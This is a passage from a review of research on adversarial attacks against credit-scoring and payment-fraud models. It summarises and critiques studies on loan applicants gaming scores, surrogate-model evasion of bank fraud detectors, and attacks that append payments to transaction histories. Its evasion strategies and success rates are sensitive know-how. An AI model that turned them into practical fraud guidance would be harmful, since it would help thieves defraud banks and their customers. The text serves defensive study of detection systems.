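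Simonetto and colleagues conclude that an attacker must know the rules, partly because they counted any record that broke a rule as a failure. The conclusion also fits someone who submits a finished row of data better than someone who fills in a form. For example, the lender calculates the monthly instalment, so the applicant satisfies the rule about instalments without knowing it exists.

The queries that the genetic search needs are a more serious obstacle. In its smallest test, the search called the model 2,500 times per application, and TabTransformer still flagged 25.8% of the bad loans. With 10,000 calls, it flagged 15.0%. Loan officers in the European study averaged only 1.83 attempts per application. The search also uses the model's estimated probability, although the paper describes this attacker as seeing only a yes or no. A refused applicant would learn much less from each attempt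 than the search does.

The same team's *TabularBench* (2024) turned the combined attack into a standard test. It covers more than 200 models and seven kinds of defence in finance, healthcare and security. Other researchers can submit models, which should make results easier to compare. However, the benchmark is for neural networks, and most banks in the ECB workshops scored credit with tree-based models.

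### Training against several attacks at once

A lender that trains its model on one attack may still be vulnerable to another. In September 2026, Niewzwaag and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer. They limited the attacks to the six fields they thought an applicant could edit.

Three of the four attacks follow the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step, while PGD takes 40 small ones. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision, with no fixed limit on the size of that change. Salt-and-pepper noise, the fourth, pushes some numbers to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories, so the result looks more like data errors than carefully chosen false statements.

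For adversarial training, the team used 80% ordinary records and 20% records altered by a single attack or, in mixed training, by several. The table gives the transformer's area under the ROC curve on Lending Club. FGSM gave almost the same results as PGD.

| Altered records in training | Unaltered test | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
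| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on PGD helped against the other gradient-based attacks but not against salt-and-pepper noise. Mixed training did well against every attack tested and barely reduced performance on unaltered data. DeepFool lowered the undefended transformer's performance score from 0.905 to 0.856 and the share of defaulters it caught from 75.9% to 50.5%. Averaged over further runs in the paper's appendix, the share caught under DeepFool was 60.2%.

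Strangely, the defended transformer ranked attacked applications better than honest ones, at 0.976 compared with 0.902. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that PGD and FGSM shift the editable fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The attacks were designed to make defaulters look like good borrowers. They apparently left good borrowers' records alone, since the undefended transformer classified 84.0% of good borrowers correctly both with and without the attacks. If so, every tampered record belonged to a defaulter, and the model could score well by detecting the tampering.

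Real applicants wouldn't fit that pattern, because many people who exaggerate their income go on to repay, and they don't all exaggerate by the same amount. A model trained this way might treat those who would repay as defaulters, but the experiment didn't test this. The results for DeepFool, which makes changes of varying size, are probably a better guide to how well the defence works.

The Lending Club scores may be too high. All three models reached about 0.90 on unaltered data, while those in a 2023 paper by Simonetto and colleagues reached only 0.71 to 0.72 on loans from the same platform. Simonetto and colleagues warn that most ready-made versions of the data contain leakage, where a field gives away the outcome. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed the issue date for this reason but kept many other fields, and they don't compare their scores with the lower ones.

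They repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another US lending platform, where the models scored 0.70 to 0.71 on unaltered data. The attacks did far more damage there. The undefended neural network fell from 0.698 to 0.587 under PGD and to 0.545 under DeepFool, not much better than guessing. Mixed training raised these two figures to 0.758 and 0.759. The transformer, which had gained most from training on Lending Club, gained little on Prosper.

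The paper says the gradient-based attacks did the most damage on both platforms, but its figures don't support this. On Lending Club, salt-and-pepper noise hurt the undefended neural network more than any other attack, cutting its score from 0.901 to 0.855. The noise had little effect on Prosper. It appears to be the only attack that switched categories such as the postcode, so the Lending Club models may have relied heavily on one of them. A category that revealed the loan's outcome would explain both this reliance and the high scores, but nobody has checked for one.

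Niewzwaag and colleagues call their attacks "stylised approximations" and accept that these don't fully account for what is feasible, what borrowers could gain or how lenders verify statements. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about how well defences against one attack work against another than about how much fraud a lender would prevent.

### When applicants know the rule

In all these experiments the lender builds a model and the attacker then reacts to it. A lender that expects a reaction can choose a different rule from the start. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) analysed this as a game in *Strategic Classification*. The lender publishes its rule f, and an applicant with true features x then presents whatever version x′ gives the best result:

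x′ maximises g × f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and g and c are the gain and cost from the previous section. The lender now picks f with the applicant's response in mind.

Suppose a lender looks only at savings, and people with at least €1,000 usually repay. Approval is worth €200 to each applicant, and making savings look €1 higher costs €0.50, so applicants gain nothing by inflating their savings by more than €400. If the lender publishes a cut-off of €1,000, everyone with at least €600 gets the loan. If it publishes €1,400, only those with at least €1,000 find it worthwhile to reach the cut-off, so the lender approves exactly the people it wanted.

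The correction forces some qualified applicants to spend money to look richer. Someone with real savings of €1,200 used to qualify without doing anything and must now spend €100. Someone with exactly €1,000 must spend €200, which is all the loan was worth. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that the more a lender protects itself in this way, the greater the burden on qualified applicants. This burden can be greatest for groups that are already disadvantaged.

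The correction also depends on everyone facing the same cost. If a practised forger pays only €0.25 for each euro added, adding up to €800 is worthwhile, so a forger with €600 reaches the higher cut-off. The stricter rule then accepts this bad borrower and refuses a good one who has €1,300 and won't falsify anything.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a near-optimal rule is practical to compute when costs have a simple structure, as in the savings example, but that the general problem is computationally hard. They also assumed that applicants know the rule exactly, which few borrowers do, and their method requires someone to supply the costs.

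### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

Some lenders in Kenya and elsewhere score people without a credit history from the way they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran a field experiment, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, to measure how hard it is for people to manipulate such data. They recruited more than 1,500 people in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded their phone use, and paid them according to how a decision rule classified them. The researchers changed what the rules rewarded to see how far people altered each behaviour for a given payment.

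Some behaviours were much easier to fake than others. Participants could easily send more text messages, but incoming calls depended on other people. Simple measures, such as the average length of calls, were easier to manipulate than complex ones, such as how much call length varied.

The team used these estimates to build rules that rely less on behaviours people can easily change, unless those behaviours predict well enough to be worth using anyway. When participants knew how the rules worked, these rules predicted better than ones built by standard methods. The estimates are stronger evidence than the costs that Kireev and colleagues had to assume, because they are based on what people did.

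The experiment paid participants cash rather than lending to them, though, so it doesn't show whether those who gamed a score would have repaid a loan. Participants also risked nothing by sending extra messages, which is legal, whereas inventing an employer on a loan form is fraud. The method should carry over to credit applications, but the measured costs probably won't.

### Gaming and improvement

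An applicant who raises a score may or may not have become more likely to repay. Researchers call the change gaming if only the score moves and improvement if the chance of repayment moves too. The difference is easiest to see on a traditional scorecard, which Hashemi and Fathi (2020), in *PermuteAttack*, describe with this formula:

score = 600 + (15 / log 2) × log(odds / 20)

The odds are the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. A score of 600 means odds of 20 to 1, and every extra 15 points doubles them. The lender in the first section earns €500 on a repaid loan and loses €6,000 on a default, so it breaks even at odds of 12 to 1, or a score of about 589.

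An applicant with a score of 585 has odds of repaying of 10 to 1, so the lender would lose about €91 on average and should refuse. If the applicant reaches 600 by leaving a debt off the form, the lender approves the loan but still loses about €91 on average, because the borrower hasn't changed. If the applicant instead reaches 600 by repaying the debt, and the odds really do rise to 20 to 1, the lender earns about €190 on average.

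A lender that tries to block every change therefore also blocks the useful ones. It would do better to rely on features that people can improve only by becoming safer borrowers, but past loans don't reveal which those are. People with savings accounts may default less because savings help them through a bad month, or because careful people open savings accounts. Persuading an applicant to save would help only in the first case. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) showed that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires solving this kind of causal problem.

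Lenders can look for gaming by comparing default rates among borrowers with the same final score, as Berg and colleagues did when they compared loans that took few attempts with loans that took many. But applicants who were refused at first may be riskier in ways the score misses, so a higher default rate among them doesn't prove that they lied.

### Whether reasons for refusal help manipulators

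Refused applicants often have a right to know why. US rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to give the specific main reasons, such as too much debt for the applicant's income. Lenders don't have to reveal the formula or say how much less debt would have been enough. In the European Union, a recital to the General Data Protection Regulation refers to a right to get an explanation of automated decisions and to challenge them. Recitals guide how the regulation is interpreted but aren't binding.

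A counterfactual explanation goes further and describes a change that would have altered the result. Hashemi and Fathi, who worked at Royal Bank of Canada and its research institute, give the example of an applicant with a score of 700 who would have scored 780 with an income of $85,000 and five years of credit history. They found such changes with an attack that uses a genetic search to replace an applicant's values with values from other records. The search favours versions with few changed fields and stops when the decision changes.

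The same program can therefore produce both advice and instructions for fraud. Hashemi and Fathi's definition of an adversarial change fits fraud better, because the change must not alter the true class, so a borrower who was going to default still defaults. Advice based on such a change would help the applicant get a loan without making them more likely to repay it, which is gaming. For the lender to benefit as well, the search would have to be limited to changes that affect repayment.

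How much a manipulator gains from an explanation depends on how precise it is and whether the lender checks the field. Applicants already know that lenders prefer higher incomes and smaller debts, so "your debts are too high" reveals little to a manipulator. It can still help an honest applicant, who might repay a debt, apply for less or discover that the credit bureau has recorded somebody else's loan. An exact figure is more useful to a manipulator. The European loan officers needed repeated attempts to find a debt figure that passed, and an exact counterfactual explanation would have given it to them at once.

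In the example from Hashemi and Fathi, a dishonest applicant could claim an income of $85,000 the same day if nobody asked for proof, but would have to wait to reach five years of credit history. A lender could therefore give exact figures for fields it verifies and only general reasons for the others. General reasons should help honest applicants more than people who lie once. Their effect on fraud rings is harder to judge, because a ring can collect the reasons given to dozens of identities and work out the missing details. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving refused applicants different amounts of detail at random and comparing how many reapplied, what they changed and whether they repaid.

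## Payment fraud: finding a transaction that passes

A loan applicant can type a false income straight into the lender's records. A thief making a payment has less direct control over a fraud model's inputs, because these are mostly aggregated features that also depend on the victim's earlier payments.

### One payment changes many features

An attack program designed for images changes each feature independently of the others. It might calculate that a fraudulent transaction would pass if the victim's 30-day record showed three payments, a total of €900 and a mean of €200. That record is impossible, because three payments totalling €900 have a mean of €300.

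Suppose the victim has made two payments in the past 30 days, totalling €400. A third payment of €500 brings the total to €900 but raises the mean from €200 to €300. A third payment of €200 keeps the mean at €200 but brings the total only to €600. In general, if the victim has made n payments with a total of S, a new payment of amount a gives

count = n + 1, total = S + a, mean = (S + a) / (n + 1)

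The thief picks one number, a, and all three features follow from it. The count can't fall unless the thief waits for older payments to drop out of the 30-day window. Real models have many more linked features. Carminati and colleagues built one set that combines the amount with 26 aggregated features. There are so many because the bank computes counts and totals for the whole account and again for each payee and network address.

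The team also tested attacks without this obstacle, assuming an insider could write aggregated records directly into the bank's system. With two standard attacks, 98% to 99% of the altered frauds fooled a neural network. Only 16.1% of these records fooled a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, even though it had the same training data and features. A third attack fooled the network 12% of the time and the forest 9.3%. The attacks also had to change some features greatly, so this would be a poor method even if such access were possible.

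### Searching through possible payments

Carminati and colleagues therefore reversed the order of the work. Their program starts with a payment the thief could really make, adds it to the victim's history, computes the features and uses a surrogate model to check whether the result looks fraudulent. If it does, the program discards it and tries another payment. The payee is fixed because the money has to reach an account the thief controls, so only the amount and time can vary. The team also set the amount in advance, which left the program to choose from a short list of times and decide whether to make the payment.

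The team used two sets of real transfers. One covers January 2012 to August 2013 and has 548,833 transfers by 53,243 users. The other covers October 2014 to February 2015 and has 470,801 transfers by 58,481 users. Bank experts helped design the synthetic frauds, which vary in total amount, number of payments and duration. In one example, a thief takes €10,000 in 24 transfers over a day, or about €417 an hour.

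The black-box attacker trained a surrogate model on the older data and knew one month of each victim's payments. The bank trained its detectors on the newer data up to January, and the attacks took place in February. The team assumed the bank could inspect 1% of payments, so a fraud escaped if it ranked below the riskiest 1%. In three versions of the attack, the attacker tried to make 20 payments of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000 per victim.

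The table gives the range across these versions. It also shows how many ordinary synthetic frauds each detector missed in an earlier check. The paper doesn't compare those misses with the attack results.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Attack payments missed | Victims with at least one fraud detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
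| Trees combined with anomaly detection | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer, in use at the bank | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The paper summarises its evasion rates as 60% to 100%, depending on the detector, though a few were as low as 45%. The attack made a large difference against the random forest, which had caught nearly every ordinary fraud, but little or no difference against Banksealer, which missed most ordinary frauds anyway. The team had kept the Banksealer settings chosen by the bank's analysts, who mainly distrusted connections from abroad. The ordinary frauds and the attacks involved different amounts, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

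A thief who makes several payments also has to escape detection each time. Against the random forest, the attack with the largest payments went undetected for only 32% of victims. The paper describes this as too risky for a real thief. However, detecting the fourth payment doesn't recover the first three, and a thief in another country may not worry much about prosecution.

The paper says that the three versions aimed for the same total, but its 1,600 planned payments add up to €4 million, €16 million and €24 million, so the amounts stolen can't be compared directly. Against the random forest, the largest payments brought in €8.1 million, or 34% of their target, and the smallest brought in €0.65 million, or 16% of theirs. Large payments were still the better strategy, but adjusting for the targets reduces their advantage from about twelvefold to about twofold.

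The amount stolen also doesn't match the evasion rates. In the version with the smallest payments, the surrogate approved 58.5% of the 1,600 payments, and the random forest reportedly missed 63% of those. That should have brought in about €1.47 million, but the reported total was €0.65 million, which would mean that only about 28% of the payments the surrogate approved succeeded. The team may have stopped counting money after the first detection, or the evasion rate, which is an average over victims, may give too much weight to victims with few payments.

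### Why partial knowledge added little

The team repeated the attack with better-informed attackers. Against the neural network, the evasion rate was 85–89% for the black-box attacker, 87–89% for one with the bank's training data and 85–93% for one who knew how the bank computed its features. Against the random forest, the rates were 60–63%, 57–59% and 52–65%, in the same order. Only complete knowledge clearly raised the rate, to 100% against every detector.

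The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, but the payee and amount were fixed, so a better surrogate could improve only the timing and the decision to go ahead. The black-box attacker also had a good substitute for the missing information, because the old data came from the same bank and the team had added synthetic frauds of the same design to both datasets. A surrogate trained on another bank's customers, with frauds the attacker had to invent, might have performed worse, in which case the bank's own data would have helped more.

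An attacker with complete knowledge doesn't have to predict the detector's decisions, because the program runs an exact copy of the detector and submits only payments that the copy accepts. This removes the risk of detection, so complete knowledge is most useful to a thief who needs to keep an account. It doesn't necessarily increase the amount stolen, because the copy also rejects many payments. With the largest payments, the fully informed attacker stole €7.7 million from the bank protected by the random forest, slightly less than the black-box attacker's €8.1 million. Against Banksealer, the fully informed attacker stole €5.3 million and the black-box attacker €11.7 million.

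### A test on a working system

Most experiments attack a model that the researchers trained themselves. In the test described earlier, Cartella and colleagues at Sony attacked a production system, which accepted 6 of 44 altered transactions. That 13.6% success rate is far below the 100% they reached on loan applications. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the data and models were different, but they suggest how much less often an attack can succeed when it moves from a surrogate to an unfamiliar target.

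An attack developed on a surrogate may fail against an unfamiliar model even when it uses the correct cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.20 and the attack stops at 0.19, the real model will block the payment if it scores it only slightly higher than the surrogate did. Cartella and colleagues suggest aiming for a lower score in future tests so that more attacks transfer. Their 13.6% may therefore understate what the method could achieve.

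With only 44 transactions, the true success rate for similar frauds could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%, assuming the 44 were a random sample. The team withheld all details of the system for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell what kind of transactions these were, how closely the surrogate resembled the target or whether the bank's other controls would have stopped the six.

### Learning from approvals and refusals

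In 2025, Lunghi and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA for a card thief who has neither a dataset of bank transfers nor the victim's past payments. They divide the features of a payment into three groups:

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

The thief controls the features x_c, which include the amount. The thief knows but can't change x_k, such as the type of card, and doesn't know x_u, which contains the aggregated features. The detector f returns 1 if it blocks the payment and 0 if it accepts it, so the thief's reward is 1 − f(x).

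For each payment, the program reads the known features and draws values for the controllable ones from a probability distribution. It then submits the payment and adjusts the distribution to draw accepted values more often. It also learns which values go together, such as a luxury shop and larger amounts.

The team compared it with mimicry, in which the thief copies the general pattern of 1,000 or more genuine payments. The main test used simulated card payments because their features have known meanings. The table shows the percentage of frauds that the detector accepted.

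| Aggregated features | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All under the thief's control | Random forest | 15 | 37 | 75 | 86 |
| All under the thief's control | Neural network | 72 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| All unknown to the thief | Random forest | 24 | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| All unknown to the thief | Neural network | 80 | 93 | 97 | 33 |

The rows with unknown features are the realistic ones for a card thief. In those rows, the random forest accepted 28% of the 4,000 attacks, compared with about 18% of ordinary simulated frauds. The neural network accepted 97% of the attacks, compared with about 19% of ordinary frauds. It apparently accepted certain combinations of amount and time almost regardless of the card's history, and the program found these combinations quickly.

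If the thief loses a card with every refusal, the table also shows roughly how many cards the attack would use up. The thief would have lost about 60 cards to the neural network in the first 300 attempts and only about 60 more in the next 3,700. The random forest would have blocked nearly 2,900 cards in total, and the thief would have learned very little from those refusals. A bank that relies on aggregated features the thief can't see may therefore be well protected, but only if its model gives those features enough weight.

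The simulated detectors were stricter than real ones in the share of payments they blocked. The team trained and tested them on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments. The random forest's reported precision of 95% and recall of 82% imply that it blocked about 4% of genuine payments, and a further rule rejected any payment with an extreme value. Ant International, by comparison, limited intervention to 0.5% of payments. A detector with that limit would have to let more suspicious payments through.

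In other respects, the test conditions were easier than those a real thief would face. The attack got immediate, correct feedback, could submit payments with no limit on speed and didn't have to handle categories such as merchant type. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge these differences and say that FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to any real system.

The detector also stayed the same for all 4,000 payments. How realistic this is depends on how fast a thief can work. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes the defender's problem at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Fraudsters adapt before the labels on earlier payments are reliable, and a short burst of fraud can cause losses before the next retraining. The proposed system uses a language model to compare each payment with recent behaviour, while a separate process learns from confirmed mistakes and checks each new lesson before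 using it. On data from a production system, it detected an emerging burst of fraud and scored higher than regularly retrained decision trees. The team didn't test it against an attacker who learns from its answers.

### Attacks that transfer between types of model

The random forest resisted both the surrogate attack and FRAUD-RLA better than the neural network did. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to conflict with this. They altered fraudulent transactions to fool a logistic regression model, then submitted them to a random forest, which has no gradients for an attacker to follow. The random forest misclassified 94% of them.

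The team used a public dataset of 284,807 card payments that Europeans made over two days in 2013. To protect customers, the publishers replaced most of the original fields with 28 coded features, each a weighted mixture of the originals. Only the time and amount remain readable. The attack, FGSM, moved all 30 features by 2.2 in whichever direction lowered the fraud score. Recall on logistic regression fell from 92% to 56%, so 36 frauds it had caught now passed. The random forest also missed 34 of these (94%). Only about 38% of the roughly 90 frauds that logistic regression caught before the attack fooled both models.

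FGSM moves every feature by the same number, which is 2.2 in the paper's example. That is a small change for the amount, which fell from 19.73 to 17.53, and for the time, which moved by 2.2 seconds, but a large one for a coded feature that went from 0.03 to 2.23. Fok and colleagues conclude from the small changes in time and amount that the attack targets abstract features more than transaction details, but those changes are small only because 2.2 is small on the scale of seconds or euros.

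Nobody can say what real payment would produce the altered record, or whether one exists. The attack changed all 28 coded features independently, but a real change, such as a different merchant, would shift many of them together, in proportions that only the publishers know.

Recall stayed at 56% when the team allowed changes larger than 2.2, probably because of the way the software ran the attack. The team suggests that the altered frauds had moved too far from realistic values, but that doesn't fit how logistic regression works. The model adds up weighted features, so a larger step in the same direction always lowers the fraud score, and a large enough step should get every fraud through.

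The 94% also measures something different from the 16.1% in the experiment by Carminati and colleagues, where altered records rarely transferred from a neural network to a random forest. Their attacks changed selected features rather than all of them at once. In both studies the two models had the same training data, which a real attacker would seldom have. Together the results suggest that random forests can be fooled when an attacker can change every feature, but are much harder to fool when the attacker controls only a few. Payment fraud is closer to the second case, although a random forest still missed most of the payments in the surrogate attack.

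### Which customers are easiest to defraud

Average success rates hide differences between customers. A €900 purchase stands out for someone who spends €20 to €40 at a time, but not for someone whose purchases range from €5 to €2,000. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) tries to predict from a customer's ordinary spending how easily a thief could defraud them unnoticed.

They first trained a surrogate detector that checks ten consecutive purchases and raises an alert if they don't fit the usual patterns. They inserted invented frauds into the histories of a sample of customers and recorded how much money the surrogate let through for each customer. They then trained a second model to predict this amount from summary figures for the customer, such as the mean and spread of their purchases, so that it could rank customers they hadn't tested.

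The data cover 3.2 million purchases by 556,256 customers of an online shop between 2010 and 2012. The table compares 100 randomly chosen customers with the 100 highest-ranked ones. The attacker had data on 1,921 customers and used a surrogate of a different type from the detector under attack. Amounts of money are averages per customer, and the figures for the highest-ranked customers come from the ranking model with the highest share of undetected frauds.

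| How the thief set the purchase | Undetected, random | Undetected, ranked | Money, random | Money, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24% | 38% | €215 | €574 |
| Amount predicted from past purchases | 36% | 58% | €245 | €540 |
| Gradient attack, aiming for late detection | 93% | 99% | €2,532 | €3,196 |
| Gradient attack, aiming for profit | 87% | 92% | €2,747 | €3,602 |

Choosing the right customers helped an unsophisticated thief most. The gradient attacks got past the detector on almost any customer, so ranking customers could add only a few percentage points. The paper's summary reports that the scores increase an attacker's profit by 54%, but its results show increases of 166% for random purchases and 31% for the attack aimed at profit.

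Customers with high scores tended to make larger purchases, vary more in how much they spent, and go longer between purchases. This is partly because the team ranked customers by how much money a thief could take, which favours those who normally spend a lot, even if the detector protects them no worse than others. Ranking customers by the share of frauds that go undetected might select different people.

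Doytshman and colleagues included only customers with at least 30 purchases, about 1% of the total. The results therefore don't cover new or occasional customers, whose histories give a detector the least data. A bank could use the same method to find customers who need an extra identity check or a stricter cut-off. The bank already has all the data, while a thief would first have to take over hundreds of accounts and watch them. In the experiment, the predictions became stable after about one week of watching.

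### What the data leave out

Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to a Nilson Report figure that Zeng and colleagues cite. Fok and colleagues used a public dataset that contains 492 frauds. Lunghi and colleagues also used it, and call it one of the most widely used in fraud research. Other experiments use frauds that researchers invented.

| Data | Period | Frauds | Main limitation |
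|---|---|---|---|
| Public European card payments | Two days in 2013 | 492 real cases | Coded features, no card histories |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | Published in 2019 | Real, 3.5% of payments | Many columns with undisclosed meanings |
| Transfers in the study by Carminati and colleagues | 2012–2015 | Synthetic, about 1% | One banking group, not public |
| Purchases in the study by Doytshman and colleagues | 2010–2012 | Synthetic | One shop, few features, not public |
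| Card payments from the simulator in FRAUD-RLA | None | Inserted by fixed patterns | Customers and terminals generated independently |

The coded dataset can't be used to test the main obstacle a payment thief faces. It doesn't link payments made with the same card, so nobody can add a payment to a card's history and recompute the monthly total. Lunghi and colleagues dealt with this by choosing at random which features the attacker controls. In their hardest setting for the attacker, the random forest still accepted 64% of 4,000 attacks, but nobody knows whether the controllable features included any that a thief can change.

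A detector trained on synthetic frauds learns the researchers' idea of fraud, and the researchers then test it against attacks based on similar ideas. Real thieves may use cruder methods that an ordinary rule would stop, or methods that nobody thought to simulate. The simulator also generates customers and shops independently, so an attacker can't infer anything about the hidden features from the type of card or shop, though in reality they probably could.

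Most of the data also predate September 2019, when strong customer authentication became mandatory for many electronic payments in the EU. The experiments generally count money as stolen once the model accepts the payment. Carminati and colleagues assume that the thief already has the victim's one-time codes, and in their scenarios the thief tries to take €50,000 to €100,000 from each account. Many customers don't have that much money in a current account, and a daily transfer limit could stop the attack even if the model accepts the payments. The bank may also delay a first transfer to a new payee or phone the customer, and the receiving bank may freeze the mule's account.

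How much these extra controls would lower the success rates depends on the type of fraud. A one-time code sent to the victim's phone can stop someone who has only a card number, but it does little against a criminal who has persuaded the victim to pay. None of the experiments covers this second type, in which the criminal can also ask the victim to change the amount or split the payment.

Newer research has begun to draw on real criminal behaviour. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fraudsters' payment sequences at Ant International to estimate which rewards would explain their choices, then generates new sequences based on those rewards. The company adds the generated sequences to its detectors' training data and reports that they help more than sequences from other generators, including in its live system.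 However, the method can learn only from frauds that someone has recognised.

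## Transaction histories: adding payments to change a prediction

When a bank scores customers on totals and averages, an attacker has to work out how one payment will change many of these features at once. Some neural networks instead take the individual payments as input, in order, much as a language model takes words. The attacker can then choose an input directly by adding a payment, but usually can't remove the payments already there.

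### How payments become tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the digital bank Nubank turns payments into tokens. One token records whether money came in or went out, another places the amount in one of 21 bands, and three more give the month, day and weekday. Pieces of the payment's written description follow. A €42 purchase on Tuesday 3 March might become "out", "band 9", "March", "3", "Tuesday" and "supermarket". Nubank first trains a network to predict the next token in customers' histories, then adjusts it to predict default.

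The networks in the main attack experiments use merchant category codes, standard labels for types of business such as pharmacies. Other models describe the merchant in more detail. Visa's *TREASURE*, for example, distinguishes individual merchants among the company's more than 150 million, although rare ones share a label.

Attacks designed for images are hard to apply to tokens. Raising a payment from €41 to €42 usually leaves it in the same band, and there are no intermediate values between a pharmacy and a cash machine. Attackers can get around this because the network represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A gradient attack such as FGSM moves these numbers in the direction that most changes the prediction, then picks the real token whose embedding is closest to the result.

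### A history that only grows

Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, give a precise definition of what a customer can do to a purchase history. Their system uses a language model to issue certificates about private records, so that people can prove something without showing the records. One certificate rates a person's knowledge of electronics from their Amazon purchases. The cost of turning a history x into x′ is

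c(x, x′) = the price of the added purchases, if x′ begins with the whole of x

c(x, x′) = ∞, otherwise

A borrower therefore can't remove three missed rent payments, and can only add other payments to outweigh them. The attacker also has to make the new payments before the bank computes the score. If the model gave every payment equal weight, six additions to a history of 268 would make up only about 2% of the evidence. The prediction is easier to change if the network gives more weight to recent payments.

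In the experiment, the histories contained 20 purchases worth $550 on average. A budget of $20 for extra purchases raised the average error in the rating from 0.45 to 1.24 points on a ten-point scale, and $100 raised it to 1.75. Breckenridge and colleagues measured error as the distance, in either direction, from the nearest rating given by any of three larger language models, so the figures don't show how far someone could raise their own rating. They also propose creditworthiness certificates for lenders, but don't test an attack on one.

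Records of past transactions are also less fixed than the formula suggests. Braithwaite and colleagues point out that a payment's amount, description and status can change as it goes from pending to approved or reversed. At Nubank, early repayments of "buy now, pay later" purchases altered the dates of old transactions. The bank now compares its records with earlier snapshots and scores customers on the records as they stood on the scoring date.

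Old payments can also drop out of the model's input, because a model reads only a limited number of tokens. In Nubank's tests, a window of 1,024 tokens held about 81 payments. Adding payments from one of the bank's three products could make predictions worse, because those payments displaced more informative ones. Revolut keeps up to 6,500 recent events per customer. According to Ostroukhov and colleagues, it separately stores the dates of milestones such as the first top-up, which remain available to the model however many payments the customer adds.

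### Replaced and appended payments

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of change on four datasets from financial institutions. Age 1 and Age 2 were used to predict which of four age groups a client belonged to. The third dataset was used to predict whether a client would leave the bank, and the fourth, Scoring, whether a borrower would default.

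The team trained the target model on 65% of each dataset and the attacker's surrogate on the other 35%. In most tests, both models were GRUs, networks that read payments in order and update a memory after each one. In other tests, the target was an LSTM, a similar network, and the surrogate was a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for patterns in short stretches of the sequence.

One family of attacks replaced payments anywhere in the history, and another appended payments at the end. Each family included a version of FGSM and a version of Sampling Fool, which trains a language model on payment histories, uses it to generate many plausible changes, and keeps the one that best fools the surrogate.

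The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed under FGSM. The appended attacks added six payments on Scoring and four on the other datasets. The replacement attack changed between two and nine payments on average, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset | Replaced, GRU surrogate and target | Appended, GRU surrogate and target | Appended, CNN surrogate and LSTM target | Appended, full access to a GRU target |
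|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 51 | 53 | 70 | 100 |
| Age 2 | 79 | 81 | 20 | 95 |
| Client leaving | 53 | 54 | 57 | 65 |
| Scoring | 33 | 56 | 36 | 86 |

Appending payments worked at least as well as replacing them on every dataset, so preventing changes to past payments would do little to protect these networks. Fursov and colleagues suggest that networks such as GRUs and LSTMs give more weight to the end of the sequence. They also say that attacks get markedly weaker when the surrogate and target have different designs. That was true for Age 2 and Scoring, but the attack on Age 1 became stronger, and they don't explain why.

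On the client-leaving data, the attacks had to add more payments to change the prediction for a client with a long transaction history than for one with a short history.

### Why 0.86 to 0.44 is not a fall in accuracy

On Scoring, the GRU classified about 86% of clients correctly before the attack, and the paper gives an "adversarial accuracy" of 0.44 after six appended payments. For the LSTM attacked through a CNN, the figures are 0.88 and 0.64. The paper's text defines adversarial accuracy as the share of clients classified correctly after the attack, but its formula counts predictions that stayed the same, whether right or wrong. The two figures in each pair therefore measure different things, and the difference between them is not a fall in accuracy.

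The other results fit the formula. On Age 1, the paper reports 0.13 changed predictions per added payment. Four added payments make that about 0.53, which is 1 minus the adversarial accuracy of 0.47. So on Scoring, the attack changed 56% of the predictions. A changed prediction can also correct an earlier mistake, and the GRU was wrong about 14% of clients before the attack, so its real accuracy afterwards was between 30% and 58%. The equivalent range for the LSTM is 52% to 76%.

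The paper's description of the Scoring dataset is also inconsistent. It lists 332,216 clients and 3,117,026 transactions, or about nine per client, but gives a mean history length of 268. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or count something else, so it's unclear how much data the result represents.

### Which changes would benefit a customer

A borrower gains only when a predicted default becomes a predicted repayment, but the attack results count changes in both directions. Suppose the model had flagged 150 of 1,000 applicants as likely defaulters, and the attack changed 560 predictions. At most 150 of those changes could have helped an applicant, and the other 410 or more would have made applicants predicted to repay look like defaulters. A test of borrowers' attacks should alter only the histories of people the lender would refuse, and count how many the lender then approves.

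The other datasets have less to do with fraud. It's hard to see why a customer would make purchases to change the bank's guess about their age, especially when the bank already has a verified date of birth. A customer might want to seem likely to leave if the bank offers discounts to people it expects to lose. None of the four datasets is about detecting fraudulent payments.

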